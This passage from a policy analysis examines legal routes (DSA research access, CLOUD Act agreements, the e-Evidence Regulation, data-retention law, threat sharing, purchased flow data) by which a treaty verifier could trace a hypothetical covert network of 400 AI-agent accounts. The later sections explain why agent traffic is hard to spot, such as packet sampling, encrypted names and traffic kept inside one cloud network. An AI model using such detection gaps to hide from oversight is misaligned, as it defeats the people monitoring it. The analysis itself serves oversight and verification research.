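The sixth condition is more restrictive, because the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. The DSA's list includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and minors. Seiling and colleagues describe this list as a minimum that can be extended. Article 34 also requires platforms to consider how "automated exploitation" of their services affects these risks, and a network of 400 agent-run accounts fits that phrase fairly well.

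Whether a study meets the condition would depend on its research question. A study of how many accounts on a social network are run by AI agents, and how they affect public debate, would fit the DSA. An investigation into whether a particular government runs a banned program through 400 named accounts would not, since it concerns a state's compliance with a treaty. A verifier could argue that a dangerous AI program threatens public security in the EU, but the risk has to arise from the platform's service or its use. A program that only stores code on a platform may be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the platform.

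Even a successful applicant could not use the data as an inspector needs to. The Irish guide says that vetted researchers may use the data only for the approved project and may not share it with anyone outside the project, including peer reviewers. A new project needs a new application, even if it uses the same data. Inspectors would have to show their evidence to other member states, but under these rules they could show only published results.

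The procedure would also warn the suspect, because a coordinator that issues a reasoned request publishes a summary with the research topic, the platform and a description of the data. A government that saw a verifier's institute asking for log-in records of suspected agent accounts could close its own accounts before the platform delivered anything. A bank's suspicious-activity report, by contrast, stays secret. If the platform ran the secure processing environment, its access records might also show which accounts the researchers had examined.

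The route for public data in Article 40(12) would suit a verifier better because it does not require affiliation with a research organisation or a commitment to publish, and no coordinator publishes a summary of the request. The research must still concern systemic risks in the EU, so the verifier could study agents' public behaviour in general but could not openly apply to investigate one state. Public posts contain no log-in records or network addresses. They might show that 400 accounts write in the same style at the same hours, but not who controls them.

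### University researchers paid by a verifier

A verifier could instead pay university researchers to apply. The researchers would easily meet the first condition if their documents were in the right language. They would have to declare the verifier as their funder and state the amount, but the DSA does not forbid funding from an international body, and a verifier has no commercial interest in the results.

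The researchers could give the verifier general findings about agents on platforms, but not a list of suspicious accounts, because the data must stay within the team. These findings would help test expert ratings like those of Bollinger and colleagues. For example, researchers with access to a social network's internal records could study accounts the platform had already removed for automated behaviour and measure how their activity differs from that of human users.

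They could also estimate how common innocent explanations are. Suppose a team finds that marketing firms run 999 out of every 1,000 groups of accounts that share a network address and post at regular intervals. A verifier that found such a group would then know to check further rather than make an accusation. The long procedure would matter less for this research, because patterns of behaviour stay useful for longer than a list of accounts. But agents change quickly, and results published two years after the data were collected might describe systems that nobody uses any more.

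The work would be useful to a verifier only if the team were free to publish results its funder disliked. A contract that gave the verifier an early look at the results, or a veto over publication, would make the researchers look like contractors and could weaken the application. Goanta and Iamnitchi ask whether access under the DSA suits forensic investigations, which they say might resemble contract research more than academic research.

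### Findings from the Commission

Under Article 40(1), the Commission can demand data directly from a platform without applying as a researcher. Its other investigative powers under the DSA include requests for information and inspections. It could therefore examine log-in records for 400 accounts if it needed them to check whether a social network was dealing properly with automated manipulation.

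A verifier could send the Commission a tip about a suspicious network of accounts, and the Commission would decide whether to investigate the platform. If the investigation led to a decision against the platform, the Commission would publish the decision, and the verifier could read about the methods and scale of the manipulation. The verifier could also pass on information from a state that did not want to be named, although the Commission would need some way to judge whether the information was reliable.

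The verifier could not expect to see the records themselves. The DSA allows the Commission to use them only to enforce the DSA, and its officials have a duty of professional secrecy. The Commission would also be investigating the platform, not the operator of the accounts. It could conclude that the platform had done enough to fight fake accounts and close the case without establishing who ran these. As with American bank reports, only an amendment to the law could give the verifier direct access.

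Vetted researchers could also send their published findings to the Commission. Under the delegated act, such findings are expected to help the Commission enforce the DSA. In practice, the verifier would receive the same published study as everyone else.

### Would a verifier damage research access?

Article 40 has advantages for a verifier because few other laws make platforms open non-public records to outsiders without requiring suspicion of a crime, and an independent regulator checks every request. All parties to an agreement could read the published findings, including parties that distrust evidence from another state's intelligence services. Universities in different countries could request similar data and check one another's conclusions.

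The argument against using this access for verification is that researchers only recently gained it and could lose it if people begin to see them as inspectors. According to Bruns's notes, platforms objected during the consultations on Article 40 that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. But if one vetted researcher passed users' names to an international inspectorate, platforms would have a real case to cite in later disputes. Seiling and colleagues say that useful access requires platforms to presume researchers' good faith, which political and economic tensions already make difficult.

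Applications from a verifier would also add to the Irish regulator's workload. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that weak applications take up places in a long queue. An unusual request for treaty verification would take even longer to assess, and a court case over it could delay other applicants. The people whose data researchers study would also have reason to object, since the law opened their records for research, not inspections.

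Most of this damage would come from using the route to identify particular people or programs. A verifier that ran only openly funded studies of how agents behave on platforms would probably do little harm, because other researchers already do similar work and anyone can read the results. If the verifier already has the names of the 400 accounts and wants to know who is behind them, it needs an authority that can order the platform to hand over the records for those accounts.

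## Cross-border orders for platform and cloud records

Police who have the names of the 400 accounts in the invented case can ask a court for a production order, which makes a local company hand over the log-in records. Such an order normally has no force against a company abroad, because a state may not enforce its orders on another state's territory. The code-hosting site, the social network and the cloud provider may well be in three different countries. More than half of all criminal investigations now include a request for electronic evidence from another country, according to *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2026), a statement by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together.

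### Mutual legal assistance

States traditionally get records held abroad through a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), in which they promise to gather evidence for each other's criminal cases. If French investigators want private code from an American site, the French justice ministry sends a request to the US Department of Justice, whose lawyers check it against the treaty and American law and may return it for more detail. A US prosecutor then applies to a court. For private code, the court must find probable cause, meaning specific facts that make it likely the records contain evidence of a crime. The company gives the data to the American authorities, who forward them to Paris.

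*Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a page by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, reports that a Council of Europe committee found in 2013 and 2014 that requests for mutual legal assistance took 6 to 24 months to answer. A review group appointed by President Obama put the American average at about ten months in 2013. The popularity of American internet services was a large part of the cause. *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Justice Department office "crushed by the volume" of requests. In many of these cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources*, the only American connection was that an American company held the data.

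Those figures are more than a decade old, but police officers in and outside the EU still named the length of the process as a main problem in a survey covering 2024, according to Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026). A company may delete its logs while it waits for the order. Investigators can ask for the records to be preserved in the meantime, but they have to know which account to preserve. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to preserve data for at least 60 days at another member's request.

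### Requests that a company may refuse

Many investigators ask the company directly for data instead of using a treaty. Among the EU judicial authorities in the same survey, 59 per cent named voluntary requests to companies as a main method, compared with 63 per cent for mutual legal assistance. The most common method, at 86 per cent, was the European Investigation Order, by which a judge in one EU country has the authorities of another collect evidence. Companies in the sample received 303,289 requests from EU authorities in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018, and 82 per cent of them went to Google and Meta. Companies supplied data in response to 76 per cent of the requests.

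Police most often want connection logs, telephone numbers and the network addresses people used when they registered. A verifier would ask for similar records to link the 400 accounts to the rented servers. Companies normally volunteer only such records, not the content of communications, and no law obliges them to answer. Fourteen EU members let their authorities collect data through voluntary disclosure, four do not, and nine have no explicit rule.

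A gap in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets American companies give foreign police customer records other than the contents of communications. Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code forbids a company that offers communication, storage or processing services to the public to knowingly divulge the contents of its customers' communications to "any person or entity". For other customer records, the ban covers only disclosure to "any governmental entity", and section 2702(c)(6) confirms that a company may give them "to any person other than a governmental entity". Section 2711(4) defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the United States, or of a state or one of its political subdivisions, so the term does not cover French police or an international organisation.

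The Act lets an American provider voluntarily give non-content records to a verifier. The code-hosting site could hand over sign-up addresses, log-in times and network addresses for the 400 accounts, and the cloud provider could name the shell company behind a server and say how it paid. Disclosing the private messages or the code would require the consent of a party to the communication or another statutory exception. Prompts sent to the model endpoint are harder to classify, because Congress wrote the definitions decades before such services existed. If the endpoint counts as a processing service, the prompts are probably content.

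If the United States joined the verifier, US delegates might see records that the company could not have volunteered to the FBI. The Act restricts the company but leaves the recipient free to share the records. Even so, a company that knew its records would reach the US government might face a claim that it had knowingly disclosed them to the government. The verifier's founding treaty could reduce this risk by forbidding the verifier to pass raw records to US agencies.

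Companies would still have good reasons to hesitate before disclosing records voluntarily. Section 2702(c)(6) removes only the Act's own ban. A customer contract may promise disclosure only under legal compulsion, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that breaks its published privacy policy. European law requires a separate legal basis for disclosing the records of users in the EU. A company that discloses voluntarily also has no warrant to rely on in court, so it has to defend its own judgement, perhaps against a government that is also a large customer.

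Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act lets companies disclose both content and records to one private body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, in connection with reports made to it. Congress could add a similar exception for the verifier. This would protect companies under the Act if they chose to help, but would not require them to.

### Faster instruments

Governments have negotiated several ways to avoid the long process of sending requests through two ministries. These differ in who may request data, for which crimes, and how much they may request.

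| Instrument | Who may ask | Offences | Data | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US agreement under the CLOUD Act | British or American authorities, through a designated office | Maximum sentence of at least three years; any crime for subscriber data alone | Subscriber, traffic and content data, including live interception | In force since October 2022 |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judges and courts; prosecutors for subscriber data and data that identify a user | Any crime for those data; generally a maximum of at least three years for other traffic data and content | Subscriber, traffic and content data already in storage | Applies since 18 August 2026 |
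| Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | National authorities in criminal cases | Any crime | Subscriber and traffic data; stored content in emergencies | Not in force; four of five ratifications |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | National authorities, mainly through central offices | Crimes listed in the convention, and any with a maximum of at least four years | Subscriber, traffic and content data | Not in force; three of 40 ratifications |

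### CLOUD Act agreements

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to produce data under their control wherever they store it. Congress passed it while Microsoft was refusing to give American investigators e-mails stored in Ireland, and the Supreme Court then declared that case moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains. The Act also allows agreements with trusted governments, whose authorities may then send orders directly to American companies. The companies can comply without breaching the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing content.

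Britain signed the first agreement in 2019, and Australia signed the second in 2021. The Justice Department also lists negotiations with the EU, which resumed in 2023. It has a heading for Canada but lists no agreement under it.

*Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, requires an order to rest on credible facts about a serious crime and to name a specific person, account, device or other identifier. A judge or another independent authority must be able to review the order. A designated office checks each order and certifies that it complies with the agreement. The company that receives the order may object, first to that office and then to its own government, which can declare the agreement inapplicable to the order.

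*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) reports that Britain had sent 20,142 requests to American companies under the agreement by October 2024. All but 37 used the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's surveillance law, and most of the requests under that act were orders for live interception. The United States sent 63 requests to British companies. Britain credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tons of drugs in the first half of 2024, but nobody has published how many of the intercepts produced anything useful.

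Salgado, a former Google official who handled such demands, also found that the agreement had not reduced the American courts' workload. The British orders were mostly for wiretaps, which mutual legal assistance cannot deliver, so they replaced almost no treaty requests, and Britain kept sending those at the same rate. The agreement does not itself make requests compulsory. Some British companies were reluctant to answer American requests because they feared liability under data-protection law, even though both governments had approved the arrangement. Companies would have more reason to worry about a request from a new international body.

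In version A of the invented case, British police could use the agreement if running the program were a serious crime in Britain. They could order the code-hosting site to produce records for the 400 accounts, or order a social network to pass on messages as the program sends them. But neither country may target people in the other, so Britain could not target a shell company incorporated in Delaware. Each government must also normally tell a third country when it targets someone there who is not its own national, which would warn the government under suspicion. It may withhold this notice to protect an investigation or national security.

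The agreement between the United States and Britain makes it hard to collect records for a verifier. Neither country may issue an order at a third government's request or to give a third government information. A lawyer could argue that this clause does not cover a verifier, which is not a government. Another clause is harder to argue around, because it bars sending data to an "international organization" without the consent of the country whose company supplied them. Consent has been slow even between these two allies. British officials delayed approving American requests to share such data with other countries while the two sides argued over how much the Americans had to disclose about each transfer.

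Political disputes could also end the arrangement, which lapses after five years unless the parties renew it. In February 2025, after press reports that Britain had ordered Apple to weaken the encryption of its backups, US intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard called the demand an "egregious" violation of Americans' rights, and members of Congress asked the Justice Department to reconsider its approval of British safeguards (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

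### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation has allowed an authority in one member country to send a binding order to a service provider established or represented in another. Under Article 1, as reproduced by EU Monitor, the order applies wherever the data is located. An American company that offers its services in the EU must appoint someone there to receive orders.

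A European Production Order requires a company to hand over data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. A European Preservation Order requires the company to keep the data, initially for 60 days, while the authority prepares a production request. As eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published* explains, a prosecutor can approve an order for any crime if it seeks subscriber data, or data needed only to identify a user. An order for full traffic records or content needs approval from a judge or court, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Some offences, including attacks on computer systems, qualify regardless of their maximum sentence. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

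In the invented case, if the code-hosting site kept the network addresses behind the 400 log-ins, the identification rule would let a prosecutor obtain them to find out who controlled the accounts, without having to meet the three-year threshold. The regulation would not cover the banks, because it excludes financial services, according to *EU e-Evidence* by Prighter, a company that sells representation services. The cloud provider may also have a partial objection to an order. When a company merely stores data for a business customer, the authority should normally go to that customer, but it may go to the provider if approaching the customer could harm the investigation, as it clearly could if the customer were a covert program's shell company.

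An issuing authority that seeks content or full traffic data must notify the company's host country, unless the crime took place in the issuing country and the suspect lives there. The host country then has 10 days to refuse. It can do so if legal privilege or press protection covers the data, if a court has already tried the person for the same acts, or, in exceptional cases, if compliance would clearly breach a fundamental right. It can also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, unless the offence is serious and falls into a listed category. The categories include "computer-related crime", but breaking a ban on autonomous agents might not count. If France made running such an agent a crime and Ireland did not, Ireland might block a French order to a platform based in Dublin.

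A company can object too, for example when the order would make it break another country's law. American companies are likely to face this conflict because the Stored Communications Act forbids them to give the content of communications to a foreign government without a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and the EU has none.

In March 2026 the European Commission opened infringement procedures against 22 member states for failing to implement the companion directive on company representatives, according to MLex's *Failure to implement e-Evidence Directive prompts warnings to 22 EU countries* (2026). Only 8 per cent of the police officers in Europol and Eurojust's survey were very familiar with the new e-Evidence rules, and 40 per cent did not know them at all. An officer from Denmark, which does not take part in them, feared that companies would now give voluntary requests a lower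 priority. A verifier would be in Denmark's position, because it too would depend on voluntary cooperation while companies had to meet deadlines on binding orders from other authorities.

### The Budapest protocol

The Budapest Convention already lets its members order a company that offers services on their territory to produce subscriber data. Eighteen EU countries have a law for using this power on companies abroad. The Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, would put orders to foreign companies on a firmer legal basis. A company would have 30 days to answer a foreign authority's order for subscriber data. If it did not, the authority could ask the company's government to enforce the order. Governments could also enforce each other's orders for traffic data, which the company would have to produce within 45 days of receiving the order.

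By November 2026, 52 countries, including the United States, had signed the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, but only four had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect. Once it does, a country that receives personal data under it will generally need the sending authority's permission before passing the data to an international organisation.

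### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN convention could eventually reach countries that will never sign a CLOUD Act agreement or join the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. By December 2026 it had 96 signatories and three ratifications, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed.

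The treaty lists hacking, online fraud and other offences, but it also obliges members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. This could be its main advantage for an AI agreement, because a party would not have to persuade the UN to recognise a new offence. The party could request evidence if its own law punished the conduct severely enough, although the other country could decline if it did not treat the conduct as a crime.

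Human-rights organisations, including Human Rights Watch, also criticised the breadth of the UN Cybercrime Convention. A government could make criticism of its leader punishable by four years in prison and then ask other members for the critic's e-mails. The convention leaves the conditions for surveillance largely to each country's own law, so a state with weak courts may use strong powers with few checks. Critics are also suspicious of the convention because Russia proposed it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on how far civil society may take part in the meetings that will oversee the convention.

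Defenders answer that Russia did not get what it asked for. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that Moscow wanted offences such as "subversion", but the final text is about hacking and fraud, and Russia plans to ratify it only with reservations. The convention forbids members to read it as permission to suppress human rights, and lets them refuse a request that they believe aims to punish someone for political opinions. Vietnam, the third country to ratify, presents the convention as a balance between security, privacy and sovereignty, according to the state-run Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

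These safeguards offer real protection, but how much depends on the government that receives the request. A German court may well refuse to help prosecute a dissident, while two governments that both imprison dissidents have no reason to refuse each other. The convention might help a verifier by bringing in states that other instruments exclude, but Western companies and courts distrust its rules.

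### Making a breach a crime

These instruments let an authority ask for records only for a criminal case, or at least to prevent or detect a crime, so a state's suspected breach of a treaty is not enough. An AI agreement could meet this requirement by obliging its parties to make the conduct it bans a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its nationals anywhere, to do what the treaty forbids the state to do.

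The maximum prison sentence would matter as much as the offence itself. A maximum of three years would satisfy the UK–US agreement and the e-Evidence Regulation, and four years would also satisfy the UN convention. Every party would have to adopt the offence, because a country without it could often refuse to help. Drafters would need to define the banned agent precisely enough for a prosecutor to prove the case, which is harder than describing a nerve agent.

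Negotiators might instead add an AI offence to the UN convention. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider a supplementary protocol, and Anjum and Abdalla describe the first proposals. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and possibly to hold payment and technical service companies liable if they should have known of the crime. Russia proposes a much longer list of offences, including the criminal use of AI and a clause covering other harmful acts through computer systems. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand urge restraint, and the EU wants any new offence to be narrow and specific to computer networks. A ban on running a defined type of agent would meet the EU's criteria better than China's or Russia's proposals, but many governments in the negotiation suspect that "AI crime" will cover speech.

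If a suitable offence existed, the verifier could work through a friendly government, as it might with financial intelligence, and that government's police could open their own case. The police would usually need consent from the country that supplied the records before sharing them with the verifier. A trial in open court would make some of the evidence public, but perhaps years after the program had moved on. Police also drop cases they cannot win, even when the evidence would be useful to a verifier.

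Prosecution suits a private company that broke the ban for profit better than a government program, whose officials won't be charged by their own prosecutors for following orders. In version A, other countries could still act, because the program uses accounts and servers on their territory. In version B, the suspect government would itself handle any request for legal assistance, as it would a request to its FIU. Chinese and Russian law also forbid domestic companies to answer foreign investigators without official approval.

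## Network records: retention law, threat sharing and purchased data

A production order can obtain only records that a company still has, and network operators often delete their most detailed records within weeks. To trace the invented program's encrypted traffic, a verifier would depend on what operators record and on any law that makes them keep it.

### What an operator records

A flow record summarises one connection. It contains the network addresses and port numbers at both ends, the protocol, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. Routers produce these records automatically, and operators use them to plan capacity and spot attacks. A router on a busy link may sample only one packet in a thousand.

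An access provider also logs which customer had which network address at what time. Many providers assign one address to many customers at once, and can then identify a customer only from the port number and the exact time. Before a computer connects to a service by its domain name, it asks a server called a resolver for the matching network address, and the company that runs the resolver can log who asked for which name.

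Operators set most of these storage periods themselves. They often delete flow records after days or weeks because the files are large, and keep address logs for months. No general US law requires internet providers to keep either, but US authorities can make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days at a time while they seek a court order.

The program's traffic is encrypted, but the carrier can usually see the service's name as well as its address, because the name appears in the opening message of the connection. A newer technique encrypts the name too. Encrypted lookups hide the name from the access provider, so only the resolver's operator has a record of it. Flow records do not show which model answered or whether a person or a program wrote the request, and unrelated services may share one address.

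A single AI agent produces little network traffic. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce 5 million tokens (word fragments) of output a day. At about four bytes each, that is 20 megabytes of text, less than a minute of high-definition video. The text would fill about 14,000 full-sized packets, and a router that samples one packet in a thousand would record about 14 of them. Streaming the answers in small pieces, or resending long conversations with each request, could multiply that number many times, but a single agent would still not stand out. If the program rented its servers from the cloud company that hosts the model, the traffic might never leave that company's network, and no outside carrier would have a record.

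### Compulsory retention in Europe

The EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications requires operators to delete or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry the communication, with exceptions such as billing. Member states may depart from this rule to protect national security, defence or public security, or to fight crime or unauthorised use of the network. The Court of Justice treats that list as complete. It does not include checking compliance with an AI treaty, so a government would have to present the verifier's work as a matter of crime or security.

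In 2006 the EU went further and made telephone and internet companies keep every customer's traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The Court struck that law down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It objected that the law covered people with no connection to any crime and set no objective limits on which officials could see the data.

Many governments kept their national retention laws after the 2014 judgment. The Swedish operator Tele2 stopped storing data, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again. In *Tele2* (2016) the Court held that a state may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime, but may order retention aimed at particular people or places. A court or independent body must approve access in advance, except in urgent cases, and the companies must store the data inside the EU. A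 verifier based outside the EU therefore could not hold a standing copy.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case brought by a French digital-rights group and others, the Court held that EU law applies wherever a state imposes duties on private companies, rejecting governments' argument that national security was entirely outside it. The Court also set out exceptions, and it widened one of them in a second case of the same name in 2024. That case concerned Hadopi, a French authority that dealt with online piracy. Copyright holders' organisations collected the network addresses of people who shared protected files and passed them to Hadopi, which asked internet providers for the names.

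| Records a state may order companies to keep | Purpose | Whose records | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' names and contact details | Any crime | Everyone's | No fixed limit |
| Addresses assigned to the source of a connection | Serious crime; since 2024 any crime, if companies store them separately from other data | Everyone's | As long as strictly necessary |
| Other traffic data, and location data | Serious crime | People or places chosen by objective criteria | As long as strictly necessary, renewable |
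| Other traffic data, and location data | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Everyone's | A limited period, renewable while the threat lasts, with independent review |

Authorities investigating serious crime may also order a company to freeze data it already holds for a short time.

The judgment's operative part, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), requires the separation in the table to be "genuinely watertight", so that nobody can combine names, network addresses and other traffic data while the company is storing them. Authorities may link an address to a name afterwards, and the Court requires independent approval only where the link could reveal a lot about someone's private life.

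La Quadrature du Net, which had just lost the case, called the ruling a "major U-turn" that allows mass surveillance of the internet (*Surveillance and Hadopi*, 2024). More neutral readers also saw a change. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes a partial departure from the Court's strict approach, and Rojszczak's *Data retention in the light of copyright infringements* (2024) notes that the earlier cases had concerned serious crime and national security.

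This change only partly helps the verifier. If it already has a network address from one of the 400 accounts, police in a friendly state have a good chance of finding out which customer used it. Evidence that the customer's server then contacted a model endpoint is harder to get, because the destination of a connection is ordinary traffic data. Outside a national-security emergency, a state may order companies to keep such data only for people or places it has already singled out, and it would not have singled out a program that nobody has noticed.

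### The pending case and the promised EU law

The Court may soon relax the rule for destinations too. Belgium's 2022 retention law covers a wide range of traffic and location data for purposes including fraud and network security, and Belgium's constitutional court has asked whether EU law allows this. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court independently, gave his opinion on 3 September 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let states require general retention of all traffic and location data if companies kept the categories strictly apart. He found that the Belgian law fails this test and leaves too much to the companies, which can sometimes decide what to keep and for how long. The judges are still deliberating and do not have to follow him.

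His approach would also affect existing laws, such as Ireland's. Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* notes that the Irish law relies on general security measures and limits on access, with no explicit duty to separate categories of data. Many platforms have their EU base in Ireland, but this law applies to telecoms companies.

The European Commission has promised a new EU-wide retention law. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), by a network of digital-rights groups, gives 2026 as the expected date for the proposal, and Root.cz's *Uchovávání dat o síťovém provozu v EU opět na scéně*, a Czech report, gives the first half of that year as the target. It is unclear whether the Commission met it. According to the Czech report, most police representatives of the member states wanted at least a year's retention in discussions in September 2025. They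 wanted the law to cover hosting companies, cloud storage, payment gateways and virtual private networks, which hide a user's address behind the provider's. They regarded the network address and port as the minimum data to retain.

Such a law would help a verifier more than any court ruling so far, because it would cover the cloud provider and the payment services as well as the carriers. But the Court would probably review it, and the condition it set in 2024 is awkward for a verifier, which finds suspicious programs by combining records, because it forbids companies to combine them in storage.

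### Threat sharing under the 2015 Act

American law relies more on voluntary sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor networks for attacks and share what they find with each other and the government. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) explains that a company may monitor its own systems, or those of another organisation that consents in writing, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017.

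A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system's security. It may be the address of a server that controls malicious software, a pattern of traffic from someone probing for weaknesses, or a method of getting past a security control. The Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that merely breaks a consumer service's terms of use. The invented program's traffic to the model endpoint would not count as an indicator, because a paying customer's requests do not endanger the endpoint. If the agents broke into other people's systems, the agents' addresses would count as indicators.

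Companies that follow the Act's procedures cannot be sued for monitoring their networks or sharing indicators. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. To keep this protection when sharing with the federal government, they must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the Act exempts such sharing from antitrust law, preserves attorney-client privilege and overrides conflicting state laws.

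The protection covers sharing among private organisations and with federal, state, local and tribal government. It excludes sharing with foreign powers, which under American surveillance law include any body that foreign governments openly direct and control. An inspectorate run by a council of member states would probably count as one. Federal agencies may use what they receive for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, such as preventing a death or prosecuting espionage, but not for treaty verification.

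An American agency could still pass on warnings. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that had broken into American telecoms networks, and says the work led to information reaching 80 other countries whose networks the group had targeted. A verifier might receive similar warnings if a banned program attacked someone, but not if the program ran without attacking anyone.

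The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and again early in 2026. In February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively until 30 September 2026. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the renewal changed only the expiry date. A further stopgap keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026.

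The House of Representatives has voted to extend the Act through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations support the extension, but a motion to begin debate on the Senate's version of the bill failed by 50 votes to 46 in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a separate long-term renewal over free speech concerns. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain.

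Companies dislike sharing information under a law that may lapse within weeks. Business groups told Congress that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearing house through which companies and agencies find and patch software vulnerabilities, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. Lawmakers who wanted AI companies to share signs of banned agents could copy the Act's protections, but they would need to redefine what companies share and guarantee the protections for longer.

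### Buying the data

A verifier might also buy network records. Some companies collect flow records from many network operators and sell access to them, mostly to security teams that trace attacks. In 2022 the news site Motherboard reported that several US military agencies had spent at least $3.5 million on Augury, a tool sold by the firm Team Cymru. A procurement record described more than 550 collection points worldwide and at least 100 billion new records a day. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the director of the National Security Agency confirmed that the agency bought flow data, including records of connections entirely within the United States.

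These purchases rely on the same gap in the Stored Communications Act that would let an American provider voluntarily give non-content records to a verifier. A company may give such records to a private broker, and the Act does not stop the broker from selling them to the government.

Critics argue that agencies are buying data they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. More than two dozen organisations made this argument in August 2026 about a Department of Homeland Security plan to pay Thomson Reuters $125 million for access to personal records, according to Common Dreams' *Thomson Reuters Slammed for Deal That Gives ICE Access to Private Profiles*. They also argued that combining scattered facts into searchable files expands surveillance even when each fact is available elsewhere. This second objection applies to flow records, which reveal little individually.

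Thomson Reuters replied that its database does not contain the kinds of information for which police traditionally need a warrant. Ronald Moultrie, a senior Pentagon official, gave a broader defence of the government's purchases of flow data. He wrote to Wyden that he knew of no law requiring a court order for data that foreign adversaries and private companies can buy just as easily. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such purchases. *Carpenter* limited what the government may demand from a phone company without a warrant. Courts could extend its reasoning to purchases, but sellers provide the data voluntarily.

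Moultrie is right that a ban on government purchases would leave the data on sale to everyone else. But the privacy objection remains, because the US government, unlike a foreign company, can arrest the people in the records.

In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not take it up. As Cuéllar Torres explains in *Why Arizona needs an end to warrantless mass surveillance*, the act would have barred agencies from buying sensitive personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Supporters have since tied the idea to the renewal of Section 702, which let American agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Section 702 had lapsed more than two months before Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) urged Congress to use the pause to close the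 loopholes. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, makes the more modest proposal that federal law enforcement be required to disclose what data it buys and how it uses them.

These measures restrict American agencies, so they would not directly stop an international verifier from buying data. A 2025 Justice Department rule, however, restricts the bulk sale of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries, and makes sellers require other foreign buyers not to pass such data on to those countries. The rule can cover network addresses that a seller links to certain other identifiers. An inspectorate with Chinese members might therefore be unable to show them its evidence. The rule exempts transfers that an international agreement requires or authorises, so negotiators could solve this in the treaty if the United States joined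 it. European privacy law would still apply to records about people in the EU.

A verifier could buy network records from a broker for a modest fee and learn which machines had contacted the shell companies' servers without asking any government. But the evidence would be hard to defend, because brokers seldom disclose which operators supply them, the records are often samples, and the accused state could say that the broker had made a mistake or served another government's interests. The broker would also see every address the verifier looked up, and a state that controls its own carriers can forbid them to sell their records.

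### Watching traffic to model endpoints

Bollinger and colleagues propose using network records to look for unknown agents. A cybersecurity director they interviewed said that a frontier-capable model needs at least 8 to 16 AI chips to run, and some designs need 72 or more. Another interviewee expected rising memory prices to make running models at home even less attractive. Few companies offer frontier-capable models, so an agent that depends on one must send its requests to a small number of known addresses. The summary of the work calls this concentration "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available".

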